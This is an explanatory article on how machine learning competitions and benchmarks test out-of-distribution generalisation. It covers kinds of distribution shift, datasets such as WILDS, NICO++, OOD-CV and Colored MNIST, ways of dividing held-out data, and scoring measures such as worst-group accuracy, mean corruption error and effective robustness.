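# Benchmarking out-of-distribution generalisation in machine learning competitions, and which methods perform well

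## What generalising out of distribution means and how a competition tests it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the ability of a machine learning model to keep working on data that differ systematically from the data it learned from. Developers typically train a model on labelled examples, such as photographs paired with the names of the animals in them, and test it on further examples from the same collection, but the model is then used on other data. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a recommender system trained on users in the United States and then used in other countries, and an image classifier trained on photographs and then used to recognise paintings. In a machine learning competition, teams build models for the same task within a fixed period, and an organiser ranks them by their scores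 on data whose labels the teams have not seen. If those data come from a new hospital, country or camera, the ranking tests OOD generalisation.

Wildlife monitoring shows how large the effect can be. Ecologists use models to name the species in pictures from camera traps, which are heat- or motion-activated cameras left in the wild. For *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a standard image network on 129,809 photographs from 243 camera traps. They measured its performance by macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each species, which counts a rare animal as much as a common one. The F1 score for a species is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's "ocelot" answers that are right) and recall (the share of actual ocelots it finds). The model's macro F1 was 47.0% on new photographs taken by the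 same cameras on other days, and 31.0% on photographs from 48 cameras absent from the training data.

The size of the drop depends on the measure and on the cameras. Average accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%, partly because about a third of all the photographs contain no animal and common species make up much of the rest. On another group of 32 unfamiliar cameras, macro F1 was higher (37.4%) and accuracy lower (62.7%). Koh and colleagues had no model trained on the new cameras for comparison, so the new photographs may just be somewhat harder. But they split the cameras at random, and the 16-point gap in macro F1 is much larger than the variation of about 1.4 points between training runs.

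They suspect the background is the cause. Photographs from one camera share a background and repeatedly show the same animals, so a model can do well on familiar cameras by linking a particular clearing with the species that lives there. That link doesn't help it identify animals anywhere else. Researchers call a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general a spurious correlation.

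### Distributions, domains and kinds of shift

X denotes the input (a photograph) and Y the label (a species). The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each pairing of input and label. Training examples come from a training distribution, $P_{tr}(X,Y)$, and test examples from a test distribution, $P_{te}(X,Y)$. The test is in-distribution if the two are equal and out-of-distribution if they differ, a difference called distribution shift. *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) also requires, in its definition of the problem, that the test distribution be unknown during training.

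The usual way to train a model is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Take n training examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a loss function $\ell$, which measures how wrong a prediction is. ERM picks the model f with the smallest average loss over those examples:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The user of a model wants a small expected loss on the test distribution, $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{te}}[\ell(f(x),y)]$. When the training and test distributions are equal, the training examples are a fair sample of the test distribution, and every correlation that holds in one also holds in the other. This includes spurious correlations, so relying on them does not hurt the model's test performance. When the distributions differ, there is no such assurance, because the training objective does not depend on $P_{te}$.

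A domain is a group of data from one source or condition, such as one camera or one hospital. Koh and colleagues write the training distribution as a mixture, $P_{tr}=\sum_d q_d P_d$, where $P_d$ is the distribution of domain d and $q_d$ is its share of the data. The test distribution is a mixture with different shares, so a new camera is a domain whose share in training was zero. If all the test domains occurred in training and only their shares differ, the change is a subpopulation shift. For example, if a model errs on 5% of daytime photographs and 40% of night ones, going from nine daytime photographs per night one to equal numbers raises its overall error from 8.5% to 22.5%. Organisers who worry about this often score a model on the group where it performs worst.

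A complementary classification asks which part of P(X,Y) has changed.

| Shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, P(X); the relation P(Y\|X) stays the same | New cameras photograph the same species in desert instead of forest |
| Label shift | The label frequencies, P(Y); the look of each class, P(X\|Y), stays the same | Impala are rare in the training photographs and common in the test photographs |
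| Concept shift | The relation between input and label, P(Y\|X) | One ecologist labels an empty frame in a burst "impala" because an impala is in the next frame; another labels it "empty" |
| Subpopulation shift | The shares of the domains | Night photographs are a tenth of the training data and half of the test data |

Researchers use these names loosely. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected published definitions of covariate shift and found that several require P(Y|X) to stay fixed, while one requires it to change. They call label shift "prior probability shift". They apply covariate shift to problems where the input causally determines the label, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label shift to problems where the label produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms.

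Real shifts also combine rows of the table. From one camera trap to the next, both the background and the species frequencies change. The relation between image and species mostly stays the same, since an ocelot is an ocelot against any background. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared training methods on seven image datasets in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), and made the same judgement about six of them, including one of camera-trap pictures. In the seventh, an artificial set of coloured digits, the domain affects the relation between image and label.

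Covariate shift can reduce a model's accuracy even though the right answer for each input stays the same, because the model has fitted the relation between inputs and answers only in the region where its training inputs lay. Many different rules, such as "spots and a long tail" and "this particular clearing", give the same answers in that region but different answers on new inputs. A model can have low training error whichever of these rules it has learned.

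Yu and colleagues note that generalisation is impossible when the test data bear no resemblance to the training data, and that it is hard for one model to handle even all the solvable shifts. Any method therefore relies on an assumption about what stays constant between domains, and a competition tests whether that assumption held for one particular shift.

### What the entrant sees before the test

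Three research problems have similar names, and the data that an entrant holds before the test are the easiest way to separate them.

In domain generalisation, the entrant has labelled data from several domains and no data from the test domain. In the camera-trap task, for example, entrants train on labelled pictures from 243 cameras and are tested on pictures from 48 new ones. In domain adaptation, the entrant also has data from the test domain, usually without labels, such as a folder of unsorted pictures from the new cameras. A method can use these pictures to adjust to the new backgrounds before it makes any predictions. Liu and colleagues also use "domain adaptation" for cases where the test-domain data is labelled.

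In OOD detection, the entrant again trains on familiar data, but the model must recognise inputs its training doesn't cover and pass them on, for example to a human expert. A photograph of a species missing from the list of labels calls for detection, since no label would be right. Koh and colleagues removed such photographs from their test set, so their task is still one of generalisation.

A competition meant to test generalisation can easily end up testing domain adaptation. Many contests ask for predictions, so the organiser has to give entrants the test inputs. Anyone who trains on those inputs is doing domain adaptation, whatever the contest is called. Organisers can instead ask for the model and run it on inputs that entrants never receive.

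### How a competition runs

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) defines a competition by an objective scoring function and by parallel attempts from independent teams within a limited time. Nearly all of its authors work at Kaggle, a competition platform that Google owns.

The organiser first divides the data into a training set, a public test set and a private test set. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes the usual arrangement, in which entrants receive inputs and labels for the training set but only inputs for the two test sets. Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, advise organisers to do a dry run within their own team before the launch. This shows whether the data are enough for the task and whether some trivial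 trick solves it, and gives entrants a baseline to beat.

Next, in the development phase, teams train models and submit predictions or code. The platform usually computes a public and a private score for each submission, shows only the public one while the contest runs, and reveals the private one at the end to decide the final ranking (Hugging Face, *Understanding the leaderboard*). *The Ladder* (2015) analyses a Kaggle contest on photo quality that used 3,600 of its 12,000 test examples for the public leaderboard and the other 8,400 for the private one.

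Organisers limit submissions because every score reveals a little about the hidden labels, and an entrant with enough attempts could reconstruct them. The limits vary widely. In the *Volvo Discovery Challenge at ECML-PKDD 2024* (2024), contestants could submit five times a day for a month, receiving up to 160 scores each, based on 20% of the true labels. In the two-week final phase they had three submissions in total, scored on all the labels, including the 20% on which they had already received feedback. The *Overview of the 2024 ALTA Shared Task* (2024) describes a contest on spotting machine-written sentences that avoided this overlap by using a new test set for the final ranking. It allowed up to 100 submissions in the development phase and three per team on the new test set.

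Tuning a model to the public score can lower a team's final ranking. In Kaggle's contest on detecting the Higgs boson, which drew close to 2,000 participants, the team in first place on the public leaderboard finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. Such falls seem to be fairly uncommon. Sculley and colleagues cite a study of Kaggle contests by Roelofs and others in which public rankings predicted private ones remarkably well. The risk of overfitting is greater when the test set is small. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) recounts that by 2024 the ARC Prize, a contest on abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks, and that its organisers acknowledged the danger of overfitting.

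A private leaderboard guards against tuning to particular examples, but it does not necessarily test OOD generalisation. If the organiser splits the data at random into training, public and private parts, all three follow the same distribution, and the winner has shown only in-distribution skill, however well the labels were hidden. To test OOD generalisation, the organiser has to divide the data in a way that creates a distribution shift. Kaggle's 2020 iWildCam contest, the source of the camera-trap data in WILDS, did this by using images from different cameras in the training and test sets.

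### Competitions and standing benchmarks

WILDS is a standing benchmark with no deadline. Koh and colleagues publish the data, the official training and test sets and the scoring code, so anyone can train a model and compute its score themselves. Only the researcher controls how often they use the test set. Stolovitzky and colleagues point to the "self-assessment trap", in which researchers who choose the data and metric for judging their own method tend to judge it too kindly, even without meaning to. A competition removes this bias because someone else chooses the metric and withholds the test labels.

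A benchmark allows more control than a contest. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare nine training methods, giving every method the same number of hyperparameter trials and repeating the whole study three times. When one method beats another under those conditions, the method is the likely reason. Contest entries can differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell from a team's success how much any one part of its system helped. The leading teams in the 2020 iWildCam contest, for example, cropped each picture to the animal using MegaDetector, an animal detector trained on many other images, and also used the fact that cameras shoot in bursts. Koh and colleagues left MegaDetector out of their baselines because its training data are not public and controlled experiments with it would have been difficult.

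Sculley and colleagues go further and treat a static benchmark as invalid as soon as it is published, at least for generative models. They have a stake in competitions, and some of the evidence they cite weakens their case. When Recht and others collected new test images for ImageNet, the most widely used image benchmark, the ranking of models barely changed, even though the original test set had been reused for years. Their stronger point concerns contamination, the presence of test examples in a model's training data. Every major language model Sculley and colleagues had tested had learned the contents of standard Kaggle test sets in detail. A published benchmark is therefore more trustworthy for a network whose training data are known than for a large model trained on much of the internet.

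A contest with hidden labels shows how well a determined team can do on a given shift, while a controlled benchmark shows which factor made the difference. Some projects become both. After the ALTA ranking closed, for example, its organisers kept the test labels private and left submissions open indefinitely, allowing each newcomer up to 999 attempts.

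## Choosing the shift and the held-out data

An organiser testing OOD generalisation must first decide how the test data should differ from the training data. This choice determines what the ranking measures, because a model that performs well on an unfamiliar drawing style may still fail on slides from an unfamiliar hospital. The table lists the main kinds of shift that image and text benchmarks test, with an example of each. Contests in medicine and the sciences test other shifts, such as a new scanner, tumour type or enzyme family.

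| What changes | Dataset and task | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing style | PACS and DomainNet: name the object in a picture | All styles but one (PACS has four, DomainNet six) | The remaining style |
| Image quality | ImageNet-C: name the object in a photograph | Clean photographs | Photographs with artificial noise, blur or compression, at several strengths |
| Context | NICO++: name the object in a photograph | Objects in some settings, such as on grass or in autumn | The same kinds of object in other settings, such as in water or dim light |
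| One property of the object or scene | OOD-CV: name an object, locate it or estimate its 3D pose | Ordinary photographs of ten kinds of object | Photographs with an unusual shape, pose, texture, context or weather; later also occlusion |
| Site and equipment | Camelyon17-WILDS: spot tumour in a patch of tissue | Slides from some hospitals | Slides from another hospital |
| Place and time | FMoW-WILDS: name the building or land use in a satellite image | Images from before 2013 | Images from 2016 or later; the worst region sets the score |
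| Subpopulation | CivilComments-WILDS: spot toxic comments | Comments that mention various demographic groups | New comments that mention the same groups; the worst group sets the score |

### How the datasets create the shift

PACS stands for photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. The changes of style are large and easy to see, but few people would train a model on cartoons to use it on photographs. Koh and colleagues consider such datasets useful for controlled study but doubt that their shifts resemble those that occur in deployment.

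*NICO++* uses only photographs and varies the setting instead. Zhang, He and colleagues chose 80 categories of object and ten domains that apply to all of them (water, grass, sand, rock, autumn, winter, indoor, outdoor, dim and dark), plus ten more domains specific to each category. They searched for over 32,000 phrases such as "dog sitting on grass", downloaded more than a million images, and kept the 232,400 for which two annotators agreed on both the category and the domain. Every category occurs in all ten common domains, so an organiser can choose which of them to hold out, as happened in the NICO Challenge, a competition built on these images.

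A new setting usually changes several things at once, so in *OOD-CV*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) tried to change one at a time. They took training photographs of cars, boats, chairs and other rigid objects from existing collections, then searched the internet for test images using odd combinations such as "car+hotdog". They discarded results that were unusual in more than one respect, which left 2,632, and removed training images that looked too much like the test images. They also divided the existing photographs so that the test poses and shapes never occurred in training.

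A ResNet-50, a standard image network, correctly classified 85.2% of ordinary test photographs. Its accuracy fell to 78.7% with unusual context, 76.2% with unusual texture, 73.8% with unusual pose, 73.2% with unusual shape and 69.2% in unusual weather. When pose and context were both unusual, accuracy fell by 24.5 points to 60.7%, which is more than the sum of the two separate losses, about 18 points. Benchmarks that change one factor at a time can therefore understate how much accuracy falls in real conditions, where several factors may change together.

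In object detection, where the model must also locate the object, unusual context lowered the score most, from 72.6 to 35.6. For classification, Zhao and colleagues cropped each picture to the object, which removed most of the context, so their results don't establish their inference that classifiers, unlike detectors, rely little on context. The later *OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds occlusion by pasting cut-out animals, plants and people over 40–60% of each object, so this part of the test is artificial.

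The last three datasets in the table belong to WILDS. Koh and colleagues chose them with specialists in each field, and looked for realistic splits on which a standard model does substantially worse. They also wanted training data from several labelled domains, so that a method has variation to learn from. The inputs in Camelyon17-WILDS are small patches of lymph-node slides from five hospitals, and earlier work suggests that the hospitals' slides differ mainly in their staining. Accuracy was 93.2% on new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on the test hospital.

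FMoW-WILDS combines two shifts. The test images were taken later than the training images, and the amount of data varies by region, with far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas. CivilComments-WILDS has no new domains, but a model trained on it can learn to treat the mention of an identity, such as "Muslim" or "Black", as a sign of toxicity. Koh and colleagues therefore measure accuracy separately on the toxic and harmless comments that mention each of eight identities, and use the lowest result as the score. Ordinary training reached 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% on this measure.

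Koh and colleagues selected datasets for WILDS on which the shift caused a large drop in performance, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often real shifts reduce performance. They left out several realistic shifts, including driving scenes from new locations and Yelp reviews by new users, because performance hardly fell.

### Colored MNIST, worked through

Colored MNIST is an artificial task in which the effect of a shift can be calculated exactly. It comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), and it is the set of coloured digits that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included among their seven datasets. The images are handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, and the model has to tell low digits (0–4) from high ones (5–9). *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) sets out the construction:

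1. Give each digit its true label, low or high.
2. Flip the label with probability 25%. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict.
3. Pick a colour to match the final label, say green for high and red for low, then swap the colour with a probability that depends on the domain. The probability is 10% in one training domain, 20% in the other and 90% in the test domain.

Colour therefore agrees with the label in 90% and 80% of the training images, and in 10% of the test images. A model could follow any of these rules:

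| Rule | Accuracy in training domain 1 | Accuracy in training domain 2 | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green means high, red means low | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Go by the shape of the digit | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Green means low, red means high | 10% | 20% | 90% |

The two training domains are the same size, so the colour rule is right on 85% of the training images and the shape rule on 75%. The odds that colour is right are 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 for shape, so the best rule for the training data follows colour even when the two disagree. ERM therefore tends to learn the colour rule, which is wrong on 90% of the test images.

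Trained networks do a little better than that. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) measured 29.9% accuracy for ordinary training, well below the 50% that guessing would give, even though they used labelled test data to choose the network's settings.

The shape rule cannot exceed 75%, because the labels were flipped at random and even a perfect digit reader cannot tell from a digit's shape whether its label was flipped. An entry can score higher on the test only by using colour the other way round, and the reversed colour rule is right on just 15% of the training images. If an entry scored 85% on this test, a judge should suspect that the entrant had information about the test data.

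Colored MNIST is a concept shift because, by the figures above, a green 2 is labelled "low" about 35% of the time in training but about 96% of the time in the test. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) describes a variant with the same digits and colours that is a pure covariate shift. Its labels have no noise, and the correlation between colour and label comes from choosing which coloured digits to include, so a green 2 is always "low" but rare in training. A shape rule can be right every time in this variant, so the same visible change of colours can leave entrants with either a solvable problem or a 75% ceiling on accuracy.

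### Measuring a shift

Outside such constructed examples, nobody can read the shift off the recipe, and researchers have to estimate it from data. Zhang and colleagues measure covariate shift and concept shift separately. Let $L_{tr}(h_1,h_2)$ be the average disagreement between two models $h_1$ and $h_2$ on inputs from the training domain, and $L_{te}(h_1,h_2)$ the same on inputs from the test domain. The covariate shift is the largest difference between the two that any pair of models in a set H can produce:

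$$M_{cov}=\sup_{h_1,h_2\in H}\big|L_{tr}(h_1,h_2)-L_{te}(h_1,h_2)\big|$$

If the inputs in the two domains have the same distribution, every pair of models disagrees equally often in both, and the measure is zero. For concept shift, let $f_{tr}$ and $f_{te}$ be the correct labelling rules in the two domains. Zhang and colleagues compute how often these rules disagree on the training inputs and on the test inputs, and report the smaller figure as $M^{min}_{cpt}$ and the larger as $M^{max}_{cpt}$.

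| Dataset | Covariate shift | Concept shift, smaller figure | Concept shift, larger figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.325 | 0.434 | 0.537 |
| DomainNet | 0.302 | 0.247 | 0.612 |
| NICO++ | 0.338 | 0.152 | 0.192 |

They also prove two limits on the test error $\varepsilon_{te}$ of a model with training error $\varepsilon_{tr}$:

$$M^{max}_{cpt}-M_{cov}-\varepsilon_{tr}\;\le\;\varepsilon_{te}\;\le\;\varepsilon_{tr}+M_{cov}+M^{min}_{cpt}$$

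The lower limit exists because a model that fits the training labels perfectly must be wrong wherever the test labels follow a different rule. For PACS, the limit is a test error of 21%, even with no training error. For NICO++ it is negative and so excludes nothing. The upper limit, 76% for PACS, is too loose to be much help. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark has a large covariate shift, which makes the task hard, and a small concept shift, which keeps it solvable.

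The principle is sound, but the concept-shift figures are open to doubt. A dog has the same label in a photograph and a sketch, so the true labelling rules in PACS should hardly differ between domains. Zhang and colleagues don't know the true rules, so they use models trained on each domain instead. If a model trained on photographs fails on sketches, its mistakes count as a difference between the rules, although they may come from unfamiliar inputs alone. The 21% floor is also only approximate, since Ye and colleagues' ordinary network misclassified 18.5% of the PACS test images.

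Ye and colleagues divide the shift differently. They assume that the labelling rule is the same everywhere and look at the features that don't determine the label, such as colour or background. Some of these features occur in only one of the two datasets, for instance a drawing style that is new in the test. They contribute to diversity shift. Others occur in both datasets but go with different labels, like the colours in Colored MNIST, and contribute to correlation shift. With p and q for the training and test distributions of a feature value z, S for the values found in only one dataset and T for the values found in both, the definitions are:

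$$D_{div}=\tfrac12\int_{S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{cor}=\tfrac12\int_{T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\;\sum_{y}\big|p(y\,|\,z)-q(y\,|\,z)\big|\,dz$$

Both lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either dataset.

To estimate them, Ye and colleagues train a network to tell whether an example and its label came from the training or test data. This forces the network to find features that differ between the two. They then estimate how common each feature value is in each dataset, assign the values found in only one to S, and compare the labels that go with the rest.

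Ye and colleagues tested the method on versions of Colored MNIST with a single training domain, in which colour agreed with the label 10% of the time. The estimated correlation shift was 0.67 when the agreement in the test data was 90%, 0.34 when it was 50%, and zero when it was 10%, where the training and test data match. Calculating the 90% case by hand from the definition, with the usual 25% label noise and both colour and shape counted as features, gives 0.65. When the researchers instead added blue, which was absent from training, to the test data, the estimated diversity shift rose from zero to 0.93 and the correlation shift stayed at zero. Two general-purpose distances between distributions barely changed with the correlation.

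By this measure, diversity shift dominates in PACS and Camelyon17, while correlation shift dominates in Colored MNIST and the original, smaller NICO. ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs that look just like those in ImageNet, also has some correlation shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) uses the same division and treats diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift.

An organiser can compute these figures before the launch, since they already hold the test labels. Ye and colleagues caution that a larger figure doesn't mean a harder test. The figures are more useful for predicting which methods will do well on it. They compared 15 specialised training methods with ordinary training, and none did better both on datasets with mainly diversity shift and on those with mainly correlation shift. A method that wins a contest with one kind of shift could therefore lose under the other.

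### The strength of the shift

The ranking can also depend on how strong the shift is. In *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added random noise to MNIST digits at ten levels. They trained networks on clean digits and digits with level 1 noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods designed for unfamiliar domains. For each method, they took the three of 20 models that did best at level 4 and tested them on slightly noisier digits.

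| Network and training method | Accuracy at level 4 | Accuracy at level 5 | Accuracy at level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Small network, Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50, SD | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |

CAD is slightly ahead of Mixup at level 4 but more than five points behind at level 5. Its lead at level 4 is about as large as the variation between models, so it is safer to treat the two as equal there. A contest held at level 4 would not have revealed the gap at level 5. Similarly, in the ResNet-50 rows, ordinary training and spectral decoupling (SD) score the same at first but are more than 20 points apart at level 6.

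Li and colleagues looked at which parts of the image the networks used. Networks given ordinary training relied on small local details, which predict the digit well until the noise destroys them, while those trained with CAD relied more on the overall shape. Noisy digits differ greatly from hospital slides, but the same pattern appeared in small photographs with simulated low light.

An organiser who can vary the strength of the shift should test at several levels and publish the score for each, because the ranking of methods can change between levels. Some methods beat ordinary training under strong noise but did much worse than it under mild noise. Testing only at the highest level would miss this, and so would averaging over levels, as is usual with ImageNet-C.

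### Dividing the data

PACS has only four domains, each a different style, which limits the choice of held-out data. Researchers usually train on three domains, test on the fourth, repeat this with each domain held out in turn, and average the four scores. This leave-one-domain-out procedure tests on every domain, so the result does not depend on one lucky choice. But it produces four different models, each tested on a single domain, and Zhang and colleagues object that in real use one model has to handle many conditions. They add that the spread of the four scores is a poor measure of any one model's consistency, because each model had different training data.

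The procedure also works badly for contests, because entrants need labels for every domain they train on. If each domain takes a turn in the training set, no domain's labels can stay secret. A contest needs a fixed split, with test domains whose labels the organiser has never released. WILDS also uses fixed splits, and sets aside additional domains for tuning, such as the satellite images from 2013 to 2015.

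A single test domain is a weak basis for a ranking. In NICO++, Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary network on autumn, rock, outdoor and water scenes, then tested it on two other settings. It correctly classified 82.3% of the grass photographs and 72.4% of the dim ones. An organiser who had held out only grass would have reported accuracy about ten points higher than one who had held out only dim light.

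Benchmark designers can also assign the domains separately for each category, which creates spurious correlations. Sand, for example, might appear mostly with camels in training and with dogs in the test. Zhang and colleagues compared a random assignment of this kind with one that avoided such correlations. Ordinary training scored 74.2% with the correlations and 78.0% without them, though the two test sets also differ in other ways.

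Organisers must also choose between natural and synthetic shifts. With a synthetic shift, they know exactly what has changed, can set its strength and can produce as much test data as they need. But success on it may not carry over to natural shifts. Koh and colleagues cite work in which robustness to image corruptions did not extend to a change of dataset, and a method that helped on a standard image dataset consistently hurt performance on satellite images. Ye and colleagues found that the best method on Colored MNIST scored twice as high as ordinary training, but had no clear advantage on two sets of real photographs.

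Natural shifts have the opposite weakness: it is hard to tell which change caused a failure. When a model fails at a new hospital, the staining, the equipment and the patients may all have changed. OOD-CV is a compromise that uses real photographs, each with one unusual property, but it depends on annotators to judge what is unusual, and some properties are too rare to collect. Zhao and colleagues dropped bottles and televisions because they couldn't find enough suitable pictures. For a competition about a particular use, a natural split that copies that use is the better main test, and organisers can use synthetic shifts to find out why entries fail.

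### Checking that the shift causes the drop

A model may score lower on the test domain because the test data is harder, rather than because of the shift. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that finds wheat heads (the ears of the plant) in photographs of fields. It is trained on European fields and tested on North American ones. If wheat grows more densely in the North American fields, the heads are harder to tell apart, and even a model trained on those fields would miss more of them.

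The remedy is to keep the test images the same and change the training data. Ideally, the organiser trains a second model entirely on labelled data from the test domain, with as many examples as the first model had. The test domain seldom has enough data for that, so Koh and colleagues instead replace part of the original training set with data from the test domain, keep the total size constant, and score both models on the remaining test images.

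On the wheat task, the model trained on the mixture scored 63.3% and the one trained only on the original domains scored 49.6%. Both were tested on the same images, so harder images cannot explain the 13.7-point gap. The gap may slightly underestimate the effect of the shift, because the mixed model has to fit both domains at once. On the satellite task, the mixed model scored 48.6% in the worst region and the other model scored 32.3%. The shift lowered the score by about 16 points, but the mixed model was still wrong on more than half the images, so most of the errors have some other cause.

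It is easier to compare new data from the training domains with data from the test domains. This comparison is fair if the organiser randomly assigned many domains to the two sides, as with the camera traps. Camelyon17 has only five hospitals, so part of the 22.9-point drop measured this way could reflect slides that are harder to read. The gap between the average and the worst group on CivilComments has the same limitation.

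For NICO++, Zhang and colleagues also trained a model on separate photographs from the test settings, and it correctly classified 90.3% of the grass photographs and 89.3% of the dim ones. The dim photographs are therefore hardly more difficult in themselves, and nearly all of the ten-point difference between grass and dim light comes from the shift.

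## Scoring the entries

When a contest closes, the organiser has several accuracies for each entry: one for every held-out domain, and usually one for in-distribution data. A ranking needs a single number. There are several ways to calculate one, and they can put the same entries in opposite orders, as in this invented example (all figures are percentages or percentage points):

| Entry | In-distribution | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Domain 4 | Mean of the four | Worst domain | Gap |
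|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94 | 90 | 88 | 86 | 52 | 79 | 52 | 15 |
| B | 82 | 80 | 79 | 77 | 72 | 77 | 72 | 5 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 59 | 59 | 58 | 59 | 58 | 1 |

Ranking the entries by mean score gives the order A, B, C. Ranking them by score on the worst domain gives B, C, A, and ranking them by the gap gives C, B, A.

### Mean, worst domain and gap

Let $\mathrm{acc}_{ID}(f)$ be the in-distribution accuracy of a model f, and $\mathrm{acc}_d(f)$ its accuracy on test domain d, with K test domains in all. The three scores in the table are:

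$$\mathrm{mean}(f)=\frac1K\sum_{d=1}^{K}\mathrm{acc}_d(f)$$

$$\mathrm{worst}(f)=\min_{d}\,\mathrm{acc}_d(f)$$

$$\mathrm{gap}(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{ID}(f)-\mathrm{mean}(f)$$

A gain on any domain raises the mean, so a large gain on easy domains can offset a failure elsewhere. The mean also differs from pooled accuracy, which is calculated over all test examples and so gives large domains more weight. If the first three domains had 1,000 images each and the fourth only 100, entry A's pooled accuracy would be 86.8%, almost eight points above its mean, and would barely reflect its failure on the fourth domain.

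Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the domain or group where it does worst, so only improvement there raises the score. Koh and colleagues typically use average performance when the test domains are new, and performance on the worst domain when the concern is a subpopulation shift. In their satellite task, FMoW-WILDS, a model with ordinary training correctly classified 55.3% of the test images from the Americas but 32.8% of those from Africa, so readers could tell little from its worldwide accuracy about whether it was usable in Africa.

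The choice between the two scores can decide which method ranks higher. *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (2025) reports experiments on the same task in which ordinary training scored higher than one version of a method called D³G on average (67.1% against 66.6%) but lower in the worst region (47.6% against 55.8%).

*Where Detectors Fail* (2026) reports a similar case in fake news detection, where the domains are topics. Two detectors had nearly equal averages, 91.58% and 91.63%, but scored 86.96% and 89.66% on their worst topics. The second is the paper's own method, so the comparison isn't neutral. A third detector averaged 88.65% but scored 97.37% on military news and 75.00% on science.

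Worst-group accuracy does not reflect progress on any domain but the worst, and if one domain is full of wrong labels, that domain determines every entry's score. It is also noisy, because the worst domain is often small. The score tends to understate a model's accuracy, more so when there are many domains or the domains are small. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% on each of four domains, and the organiser tests it on 100 images from each. The four measured accuracies will scatter around 80%, and the lowest will be about 76% on average.

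The gap rewards consistency regardless of accuracy, so an entry that guesses at random has a gap of about zero. The gap is also a poor way to compare two good models. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compares a model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift with one that falls from 90% to 76%. The first loses less, but the second is still slightly more accurate on the shifted data. The gap is useful for diagnosis once the organiser has checked that the test domains aren't simply harder.

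### Mean corruption error

Image-corruption benchmarks such as ImageNet-C have many test conditions of very different difficulty, since each type of corruption comes at five levels of severity. Mean corruption error (mCE) puts them on a common scale by dividing a model's errors by those of a fixed reference model, AlexNet, an early image network. Let $E_{s,c}(f)$ be the error rate of model f on corruption c at severity s. With C types of corruption, usually 15:

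$$\mathrm{mCE}(f)=\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}(f)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}(\mathrm{AlexNet})}$$

A lower mean corruption error (mCE) is better, and 100% means the model does as badly as AlexNet, the reference model. Suppose a model misclassifies 40% of noisy images and 40% of blurred ones, while AlexNet misclassifies 80% and 50%. The ratios of their error rates are 0.5 and 0.8, which average to an mCE of 65%. The same error rate adds more to the mCE on blur because AlexNet makes fewer errors there.

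Mean corruption error (mCE) divides a model's error on each type of corruption by AlexNet's error on the same type. This stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average, but it also ties the score to the error rates of one old network. Because mCE averages over severities, it hides changes in ranking between mild and severe corruption. A model can also lower its mCE just by becoming more accurate on all images, including clean ones.

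### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues introduced effective robustness to separate the last two things. They ask how much better a model does on shifted data than one would expect from its accuracy on ordinary data. The expectation comes from a baseline function β, which gives the usual OOD accuracy of a model with a given in-distribution accuracy:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{OOD}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{ID}(f)\big)$$

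A model has an effective robustness of zero if it does as well out of distribution as ordinary models with the same in-distribution accuracy. For the three invented entries, OOD accuracy is the mean over the four domains. If ordinary models lose 12 points under this shift, β is in-distribution accuracy minus 12. Entry A's expected OOD accuracy is then 82%, but it reaches only 79%, so its effective robustness is −3. Entry B gets +7, and entry C gets the highest score, +11, even though it misclassifies 41% of the test images.

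For this reason Taori and colleagues pair it with a second score. Relative robustness compares a model f′ that uses some robustness technique with the same model f without it:

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_{OOD}(f')-\mathrm{acc}_{OOD}(f)$$

They consider a technique useful only if its effective robustness and relative robustness are both positive, which they found was rare. One test used neighbouring frames from two sets of videos, and counted a model as right only if it was right on the worst frame in each group. Models trained to resist tiny deliberate changes to the pixels had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on one set and +4.9 on the other. But the relative robustness of the ResNet-50 versions averaged −8.5 and −0.7, so the training had made them less accurate on the same videos.

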